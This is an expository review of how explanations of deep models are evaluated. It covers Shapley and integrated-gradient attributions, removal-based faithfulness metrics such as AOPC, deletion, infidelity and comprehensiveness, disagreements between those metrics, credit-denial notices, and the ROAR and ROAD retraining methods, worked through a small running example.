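# Evaluating explanations of deep models: trustworthiness, robustness, complexity, generalization and objectiveness

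## What is being scored and why several axes are used

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to find out why a model produced a given output. This is hardest for deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of numerical parameters, sometimes far more, that training adjusts to fit data. The parameters are enough to compute the output for a photograph or a loan application, but people cannot read the reasons for that output from them. Researchers have therefore written many explainers, which are algorithms that take a trained model and one of its outputs and return an explanation, usually a score for each part of the input.

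When an image classifier labels a photograph "bird", an explainer can score each pixel by its contribution to that label and show the scores as a heatmap over the picture. If the network works as intended, the beak and wing will be bright. For a credit model that rejects a loan application, the explanation is a short list of how much each factor raised or lowered the score. Existing debts might have lowered it more than a recent change of job, while income raised it. The applicant can use the list to decide what to change before applying again. Regulators also want such lists. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adverse action notices under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

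Explanations such as heatmaps and lists are much harder to check than to produce. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter either had not tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did.

### Attributions, baselines and the Shapley value

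The model is a trained function f that takes an input x made of n features (pixels, words, entries on a form) and returns a number, such as the score for "bird". An attribution is a list of n numbers, one per feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to that output. The explainer is the algorithm that produces the attribution. Terms vary across papers. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) calls the algorithm the "explanation" and its output the "explanans", while *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) uses "interpretation algorithm" and "interpretation". Most metrics score individual attributions, and researchers then average the scores over many inputs to evaluate the explainer.

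Saying that a feature contributed to the output means comparing the output with what it would have been otherwise. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, the obvious attribution for a feature is its weight times its value. Chen and colleagues point out that this product implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. A baseline makes the comparison explicit by specifying the value that replaces a "removed" feature, such as zero, a blur or the dataset mean. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attributions relative to a baseline input, which for an image might be all black. They also want the attributions to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness.

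The choice of baseline can change an explanation substantially. Chen and colleagues take a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its prediction for one man against an all-zero baseline. Gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code "male" as 0, but −10 if they code it as 1 and the model's weights are adjusted to give identical predictions. The choice also matters for images, where a pixel that already matches the baseline can receive no attribution.

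Many explainers rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Chen and colleagues introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every group of the others, note how much the profit rises when this employee joins, and average the rises with suitable weights. For a model, the features are the employees, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S keep their real values and the rest take baseline values, and the share of feature i is

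φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. An equivalent recipe is to add the features one at a time in a random order, record how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all orders. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so for an image nobody computes the value exactly, and explainers estimate it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought the idea to a wide audience under the name SHAP.

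### The missing ground truth

A classifier is easy to score because its test images are labeled, but explanations have no labels to check against. The correct answer would state what the model's prediction is actually based on, which is what people use an explainer to find out. An odd heatmap could therefore mean either that the explainer failed or that it correctly showed that the model relies on odd features.

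*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a well-known case of the second kind. The team compared two classifiers, both accurate on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, the heatmap of a deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap of an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained no horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text that nobody had noticed. The team edited the pictures to test whether the heatmap was right. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse prediction but barely affected the deep network's, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The explainer had therefore correctly shown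 that the model was bad, since it relied on the tag to recognise horses. By clustering heatmaps, the team later found that the deep network also used an irrelevant cue, recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edge of the image.

An explanation can also look convincing without reflecting the model, which is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, an explainer that traces the output back to the pixels and drops negative values on the way, hardly changed, even when none of the learned weights remained. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no model, and they looked convincing because edges tend to lie on objects.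 *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the check. This finding does not change the principle that an explainer whose output is independent of the model cannot explain it.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a sensible heatmap may mean that the model and the explainer both work, or that both are flawed and the explainer's faults hide the model's. An odd heatmap may mean that only one of them has failed. A viewer who guesses wrong either loses trust in a good model or, worse, gains trust in a bad one.

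To create a known correct answer, some researchers add an irrelevant object to an image and expect the explainer to give its pixels a score of zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, object that this assumes the network has not learned to use the object, which is uncertain. The source tag on the horse pictures was irrelevant to the horse, but the network used it, so an explainer that gave it zero would have been wrong.

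Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors of the model, errors of the explainer, and artefacts of the altered images used in the test. They turned to axioms instead and derived integrated gradients, an explainer that averages the slope of the output along the straight line from baseline to input. But axioms do not yield a single right answer. For example, the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), has an output of 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to x1, the smaller value and so the one that limits the output, whereas the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. These two principled explainers give different results even though the function is completely known, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

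### Three kinds of test

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort methods of testing explanations by how much they involve people. The most direct method gives explanations to real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Human-written explanations serve as the baseline. These experiments provide strong evidence but are expensive to run.

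A cheaper kind of evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. The third kind involves no people. A researcher uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formulas are most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the class of model or the measure. They also accept formulas when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical.

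In practice, researchers test explanations with formulas more often than with user studies, and the axes mostly organise the formula-based tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test whether explanations match the model, while 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the human check on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by such errors.

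### The five axes

No formula can compare an explanation with the truth, so researchers test for properties that a true explanation should have. Each property is at best a necessary condition. For example, *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) argues that most quantities that depend on the model will pass the random-weights check, including many that plainly explain nothing. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true, so researchers run several tests that catch different faults.

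Users also need different things from an explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on a false entry wastes effort. The scientist can weed out false entries and would rather read a long list than miss a discovery. A single overall score would not show which of them an explanation suits.

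Dembinsky and colleagues gathered metrics from 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups. Authors divide this material in competing ways, and the five axes used here are one possible division:

- Trustworthiness measures faithfulness, that is, how far an explanation reflects what the model does. Does the output really depend on the features with high scores?
- Robustness measures how much an explanation shifts when the input changes slightly. Do two almost identical loan applications receive almost the same list?
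- Complexity measures how much effort an explanation demands of its reader, which in formulas comes down to some notion of size. Can a person take it in?
- Generalization measures how far an explanation carries over from one trained copy of a model to another. Does the attribution reflect something the network learned from the data, or an accident of one training run?
- Objectiveness measures how far an explanation is independent of human expectations. Does the heatmap show what the model used or what the viewer hoped to see?

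"Trustworthiness" describes the explainer, not the model. Li and colleagues call an interpretation algorithm trustworthy if it properly reveals the model's underlying rationale, whether or not the model decides correctly, so the heatmap of the source tag was a success by that standard.

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) applies "generalizability" mainly to explanations that are themselves predictive models, such as a set of decision rules, and uses it to mean accuracy on test data. An attribution predicts nothing by itself, so for attributions the word here means how well they carry over between trained copies of a model.

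"Objectiveness" can describe the explanation or the scoring. Zhang and colleagues call an explanation objective when it reports the network's processing instead of what looks reasonable to people. Elsewhere, "objective" describes a metric that needs no human judge, so everyone who computes it gets the same number. A program that computes how much of a heatmap falls inside a hand-drawn box around a bird is objective in this second sense, but it measures plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect, and a plausible heatmap may be unfaithful to the network.

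### A running example

The metrics are easier to compare on a model small enough that nobody doubts how it works. Take

f(x) = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3·x4

with input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero for every feature. The output is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. At the baseline it is 0, so a complete attribution has 6 to share out.

Explanation A consists of the Shapley values, (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5). Feature x1 always adds 3 to the output and x2 always adds 2, whatever other features are present. Feature x3 adds 1 if x4 is already present and nothing otherwise. Since x4 comes before x3 in half of all orders, x3 adds 0.5 on average, and by symmetry so does x4. Integrated gradients gives the same four values, so the two methods do not disagree here as they do on min(x1, x2).

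Explanation B is (5, 1, 0, 0), and its explainer returns these numbers for every input and model, even f(x) = 10·x4. For the present model and input, B looks plausible because its numbers add up to 6 and correctly rank x1 first and x2 second. But x1 contributes 3, not 5, and B assigns zero to x3 and x4, although setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1. Similarly, the edge detector in the comparison by Adebayo and colleagues produced convincing pictures without using any model. B will do well on several of the five axes because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable and one with only two non-zero entries is quick to read.

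## Trustworthiness, measured by removing features

Explanation B should do badly on trustworthiness, since its explainer returns the same numbers whatever the model does. Researchers mostly test trustworthiness by removing features, which means replacing them with baseline values. The output should change if the model relies on a replaced feature and stay the same if the model ignores it. A removal metric checks whether the explanation matches these changes.

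The metrics differ in how much of the explanation they use. Pixel flipping and deletion curves use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity use the attribution values. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only a short list of top features. B ranks the features correctly but gives them values of the wrong size, so faithfulness correlation and infidelity can detect its errors, but pixel flipping and deletion curves cannot.

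### Removing features in order

Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping in their 2015 paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They used small images of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, so they could remove a pixel's information by inverting it. They flipped the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how the classifier's score fell. They also tested whether pixels with negative scores for a class were evidence against that class. For images of a 3, they computed the heatmap for the wrong answer 8 and flipped the most negative pixels first. The score for 3 fell sharply, and at some intermediate stages the classifier labeled the image an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well, as the score for 9 rose only moderately.

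Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to color photographs. They treat a heatmap as nothing more than an ordered list of image regions r1, r2, …, rL, with the most relevant first. The procedure starts from the intact image x(0). At step k it replaces region rk with random values, which gives the image x(k), and records the output. The score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

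AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x(0)) − f(x(k)) ], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

and then averaged over images. If the top regions really matter most, the output falls early and the AOPC is large.

Samek and colleagues used this test to compare three explainers on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels per image, or 15.7% of the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which comes from the pixel-flipping paper, passes the output score back through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. It had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Bach co-wrote both papers, but Samek and colleagues argue that the test does not favor his explainer, because the test does not use the rule that keeps the total constant. They also included a random order as a control. On one collection, heatmaps built from the slope of the output at each pixel scored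 below it. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its slopes were unreliable on these unfamiliar images.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the same idea into two metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets the top-ranked pixels to zero a batch at a time and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under the curve, and a small area is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a large area is good.

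Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image because pasting them onto a blank canvas creates sharp false edges, and a classifier may mistake an oval pasted region for a balloon. Blurring the canvas reduces this problem. They don't use blurring for deletion because it would remove too little information, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

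They used the metrics to compare their own explainer, RISE, with three others on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With one standard network, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. The next best explainer, LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, had 0.122 and 0.694. Both metrics ranked the four explainers in the same order. But RISE's lead is not surprising, because it covers random parts of the image and records the output, which is close to what the metrics do.

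Deletion and insertion can favor different explainers. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), RISE does especially well on insertion, while the paper's own explainer does best on deletion. Deletion starts from the real image and favors sharp heatmaps, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from that image and favors spread-out heatmaps, which bring in useful secondary detail early. The paper treats deletion as the better measure because it tests the model closer to the input being explained.

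In the running example, A and B both rank x1 first and x2 second, with x3 and x4 tied. Removing the features in that order takes the output from 6 to 3, 1, 0 and 0. This deletion curve is the same for both explanations, with an area of 1.75 under it and an AOPC of 4. Inserting the features in the same order onto the zero baseline gives 0, 3, 5, 5, 6 for both.

The tie would occur with any model, because a metric that uses only the order of the features gives the same score to every attribution with that order. For example, (1000, 999, 0, 0) would score the same as the Shapley values. This is a serious defect if a reader takes the 5 in explanation B to mean that x1 contributed 5, but not if the reader only needs to know which features to look at first.

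A larger set of tests would still show that B's explainer gets the order right only by luck. For the model f(x) = 10·x4, it again ranks x1 first and x4 last, so the deletion curve is 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, the worst possible.

### Comparing the sizes

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, start from the requirement that the change in output should be proportional to the total attribution of the features removed. They fix a group size n and a baseline, and compute

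faithfulness = corr( Σ φ(i) over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

where φ(i) is the attribution of feature i and the correlation runs over groups S of n features. An image has far too many groups to try them all, so they draw a random sample and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate.

With n = 1, the running example needs no sampling. Removing x1, x2, x3 and x4 one at a time lowers the output by 3, 2, 1 and 1. These drops correlate at 0.995 with A = (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) and at 0.951 with B = (5, 1, 0, 0). A scores higher, but 0.951 is a high score for an explanation whose first number is two thirds too large. With n = 2, over all six pairs, the correlations are 0.982 and 0.898, so the gap depends on the group size, which the researcher has to choose.

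Correlation is also unaffected by the scale of the attributions. Multiplying A by ten gives (30, 20, 5, 5), which still scores 0.995 even though the attributions sum to 60 and the output is 6.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, partly because correlation is harder to optimize. They also allowed any random perturbation I of the input, where earlier work had set chosen features to a single baseline:

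infidelity = E [ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

The product I·φ is the change the attribution predicts, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change, and E is the average over perturbations. Lower values are better. The formula treats φ(i) as the effect per unit of change in feature i, so contributions must first be converted to per-unit effects unless each removal changes a feature by exactly 1, as in the running example.

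If each perturbation removes one feature, chosen at random, A is wrong by 0.5 on x3 and on x4 and exact on the other two. Its infidelity is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. B is wrong by 2, 1, 1 and 1, so its infidelity is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75, fourteen times as high. The inflated explanation (30, 20, 5, 5) has an infidelity of 271.25. Because infidelity compares sizes, it detects errors that the deletion curve missed.

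A has some error even though it consists of the exact Shapley values, because removing x3 or x4 alone lowers the output by the whole product x3·x4, while A assigns half of that product to each. The attribution with zero infidelity here is (3, 2, 1, 1), which adds up to 7 although the output is only 6.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the best-scoring explanation depends on the perturbation in this way. If one removes single features, the occlusion explanation, which lists the individual drops, scores best. If one removes groups of features, using the weights that underlie the Shapley value, the Shapley value scores best. If one always moves the whole input to the baseline, every complete attribution is optimal. B is complete because its entries add up to 6, so its infidelity is zero under this last choice.

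The same result shows how to build new explainers, by choosing a perturbation and minimizing the infidelity. For images, Yeh and colleagues propose removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbors remain. An explainer built this way will score best in any comparison that uses the same perturbation, so its score there is weak evidence that it is better in general.

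### Testing a short list

Explanations of text often take the form of a rationale, a set of words or passages that supports the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets in which people had marked such rationales and proposed two metrics that do not depend on the human marks. If m(x) is the model's probability for the class it predicted and R is the rationale, then

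comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's output depended on the rationale. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the output. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

Applying the metrics to an attribution requires selecting its top k words. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. They also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid relying on a single cut-off.

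With k = 2, A and B both yield the rationale {x1, x2}. The output is 1 without these features and 5 with only these features, so both explanations have a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of 1. Adding x3 to the rationale raises comprehensiveness to 6, because removing x3 eliminates the product x3·x4, but sufficiency stays at 1, because x3 contributes nothing without x4.

The two metrics also disagree on real models. DeYoung and colleagues compared scores based on the model's gradient with its attention weights, which are numbers that some networks compute to weight the words of a text. The gradient had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them. On movie reviews, for example, the gradient scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness against 0.129 for attention, but its sufficiency was worse, at 0.112 against 0.097. On those five datasets,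 a developer choosing between the two explainers would pick a different one depending on the metric, although the paper presents both metrics as measures of faithfulness.

### Metrics that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define this situation in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score, input and pair of explanations, they rank the two explanations in strictly opposite orders. Correlation and infidelity meet this definition in the running example, where correlation ranks (30, 20, 5, 5) above B and infidelity ranks it below B.

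One small model with four features and three attributions proves that no two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent. With all four features present, the model outputs 20, and removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The rationale is always the two features that the attribution ranks highest.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
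|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly matches the four individual drops, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features, x1 and x2, produce an output of only 1 by themselves, so they are a poor rationale on the sufficiency test. The attribution (2, 1, 4, 3) has high comprehensiveness for the same reason. Removing its top two features, x3 and x4, leaves only x1 and x2, and the output drops by 19.

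To show where such metrics part ways, Shanklin and colleagues describe each of them by three components. The first is a set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which one runs the model and how often each occurs. The second is an assessment, a rule that says which response counts in the explanation's favor. The third is an aggregation, which turns the assessments into one number. In symbols,

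faithfulness(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν

where e is the explanation, ν generates the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and 𝒜 aggregates. For infidelity, ν draws perturbations, ℓ is minus the squared error and 𝒜 is the mean. For faithfulness correlation, ν draws groups of a fixed size, ℓ pairs the drop in output with the summed attribution, and 𝒜 is the correlation. Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same ℓ, the drop in output, and the same 𝒜, the mean. They differ only in ν, since AOPC uses a whole series of removals where comprehensiveness uses one.

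Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The scheme covers only metrics that test a fixed model on altered inputs, not those that retrain the model after removing features.

From these reconstructions they argue that faithfulness is underspecified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behavior accurately, but accuracy can be checked only against a definite claim, and an attribution does not include one. A reader can take it as a prediction of how far the output will move, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few important features. Similarly, a rationale may mean that the selected words are necessary for the model's output or that they are sufficient for it. On this view, an auditor whose metrics give conflicting results should work out what the user is meant to learn from the explanation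 and choose the metric that tests that, rather than look for a single correct metric.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a similar position on the explainers themselves in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They hold that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline and the perturbations, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions.

### The case of credit-denial notices

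Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on the notices that US creditors must send when they refuse a loan. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered. The rules therefore require faithful explanations, but they prescribe no single method for selecting the reasons.

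The test case is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names the largest contributors. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. They then examine two of its design choices.

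One choice is the reference profile. Nair and colleagues allow several but illustrate the method with a strong applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting supports using an applicant who only just qualifies. The notice explains why the bank refused a person's loan instead of approving it, and it should help that person see where the application fell short. One of the official examples also compares the refused applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. In this case the setting narrows the choice of reference profile, as their theory predicts.

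The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and it is unclear which treatment suits this setting. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named. If the bank had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

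This is the x3·x4 problem from the running example, applied to a refused loan. Ranking factors by their individual effects does not always solve it. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so each factor's individual effect is zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

### Open choices or bad measurement

Some of these metrics may simply be poor measures. Shanklin and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some fidelity metrics are not reliable enough for real use. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and found that metrics for heatmaps do not all measure the same notion of fidelity.

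At least some disagreement between metrics comes from their definitions, not from bad measurement. In the four-feature proof, the model is fully known and every number is exact, yet the metrics still reverse one another's rankings. In the running example, infidelity ranks (3, 2, 1, 1) above the Shapley values when features are removed one at a time, but below them when the whole input is moved to the baseline. More data or computing power would not remove either conflict.

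But the proof uses a model constructed to produce reversals, so it shows that they can happen, not how many of the disagreements on real models arise this way. The five reversals in the results of DeYoung and colleagues could reflect a real difference between words being necessary for a prediction and being sufficient for it. They could also be noise, since the gaps in sufficiency are between 0.009 and 0.015 and are reported without error ranges.

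Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the metrics differ in what they define, not in how well they compute it, because the scheme reproduces each metric exactly. Exact reproduction supports this less than it seems to, since the scheme would reproduce a bad formula just as exactly. For example, one could invert comprehensiveness to reward rationales whose removal leaves the output unchanged. The inverted metric would satisfy all the formal conditions that Shanklin and colleagues impose, but it seems to have little use as a test of important features. The scheme shows which choices a metric involves, but only an argument based on the setting can rule a choice out. In the credit case, that argument settled one of the two choices.

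A more direct way to find bad metrics is to test them on explanations known to be bad. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), which studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, did this by generating explanations from only part of the information they should use. A good metric should score these worse than explanations generated from all of it.

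Explainer B can serve the same purpose here. On a single input, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all give it the same score as A. One can defend the tie by saying that these metrics test only the order or selection of features, which B happens to get right. That defense works only for a metric that separates the two explainers over many inputs and models.

DeYoung and colleagues also tested random scores, another explanation known to be bad. On their fact-checking dataset, the gradient did better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.136 against 0.122). Perhaps the gradient found words that the model needed but that were not enough by themselves, in which case both metrics are right. Or perhaps the model's output on a few disconnected words reveals little about how it treats a whole text. Such fragments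 are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and if the model behaves erratically on them, the score is a bad measurement whatever the explanation was meant to show.

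## Problems in measuring trustworthiness and attempted repairs

Out-of-distribution inputs are a problem for every removal metric. If a model's output drops after thousands of scattered pixels in a photograph are replaced with grey, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be reacting to an image unlike those in its training data.

In the running example, suppose x3 and x4 are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1. A network can then fit the data perfectly by learning 3x1 + 2x2 + x3·x4, 3x1 + 2x2 + x3, or even 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + 10(x3 − x4). When both are 1, setting x4 alone to zero creates an input that never occurs in the data, so the data do not determine the network's output on it. The output falls by 1 in the network with the product, stays the same in the network that uses x3 but not x4, and rises by 10 in the network with the extra term.

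Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be in a real network. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

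The arrangement of the removed pixels matters too. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran pixel flipping on ImageNet and found that a random order at first lowered the output faster than Grad-CAM, an explainer that produces coarse heatmaps from a late network layer. Grad-CAM's top pixels form connected regions, whereas random removal leaves isolated holes. Wang and Wang then removed pixels at random from among the 15,000 to 30,000 (of about 50,000) that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one, so the pixels' location and isolation both seem to contribute. The two effects can't be fully separated, because changing how isolated the pixels are also changes their location or number.

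Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection that removing features creates unfamiliar inputs is incomplete. If a single trained model's output falls when features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. The problem, they argue, is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only a placeholder that never appeared in training, so the output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Knowing about these factors may still help an engineer whose model will receive damaged inputs, though not a loan applicant.

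### The choice of baseline

Every removal metric needs a baseline, and a different baseline can change how faithful an explanation appears. Suppose a researcher replaces removed features with their typical values, which are 1 for x1 and 0 for the rest. Removing the features one at a time then lowers the output by 0, 2, 1 and 1, compared with 3, 2, 1 and 1 for a zero baseline. The faithfulness correlation of explanation A drops from 0.995 to −0.33, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. A consists of Shapley values for a zero baseline, so it doesn't predict the drops under the new one. The Shapley values for the new baseline, (0, 2, 0.5, 0.5), score 0.94.

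Matching the baselines solves the problem only for explainers that use a baseline, which plain gradients do not. Wang and Wang add that nobody has given a theoretical justification for treating any baseline as truly uninformative.

A change of baseline can also reverse a ranking of real explainers. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) compared integrated gradients with three variants that combine the explanations of several noisy copies of an image. The variant that takes a plain average ranked last of the four with the dataset mean as baseline, but first when each missing pixel was estimated from its neighbours.

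One way to avoid strange inputs is to replace a removed feature with values that are plausible given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that this gives the same results as ordinary replacement only if the features are independent, and that it requires estimates that are hard to make with many features. This method also changes what the attribution means. If x3 and x4 are always equal, knowing x4 reveals x3, so Shapley values computed this way split the credit equally between them, even for the network that uses x3 and ignores x4.

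### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researcher replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the modified training images, and measures their accuracy on the modified test images. A better explainer should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

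Three popular explainers, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random order on all three image collections and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of noisy copies of the image, was no improvement. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the explanations before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than a random order.

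The main objection to ROAR is that it scores a different model from the one the explainer explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If accuracy does not fall, they argue, the pixels were either useless to the model or redundant.

Redundant features are a serious problem for this defence. For the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a correct heatmap marks the tag. But once the tag is removed from the training pictures, a new classifier can learn to recognise the horse itself. Accuracy may hardly fall, so the correct heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last redundant feature is removed. That would show that the data contain redundant features, but not which of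 them the original model used.

### Holes that give away the answer

A retrained network can also learn from the holes left by removed pixels. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which the network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If an explainer correctly marks the object as important, ROAR removes it, but the hole still shows which side it was on. Accuracy therefore stays high after retraining, and ROAR gives the explainer a low score.

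The accuracy of a network trained on the masks alone, which show only which pixels an explainer selected, indicates how much the holes reveal in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% on the full images.

Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills in missing pixels so that they are hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for their values together.

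Rong and colleagues tested whether removing the most important pixels first ranks eight explainers the same way as removing the least important first. When they replaced removed pixels with the dataset mean and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. The filling also made retraining almost irrelevant, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduces the time to evaluate one explainer from about 3,900 seconds to 33. Without retraining, ROAD also scores the original model, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

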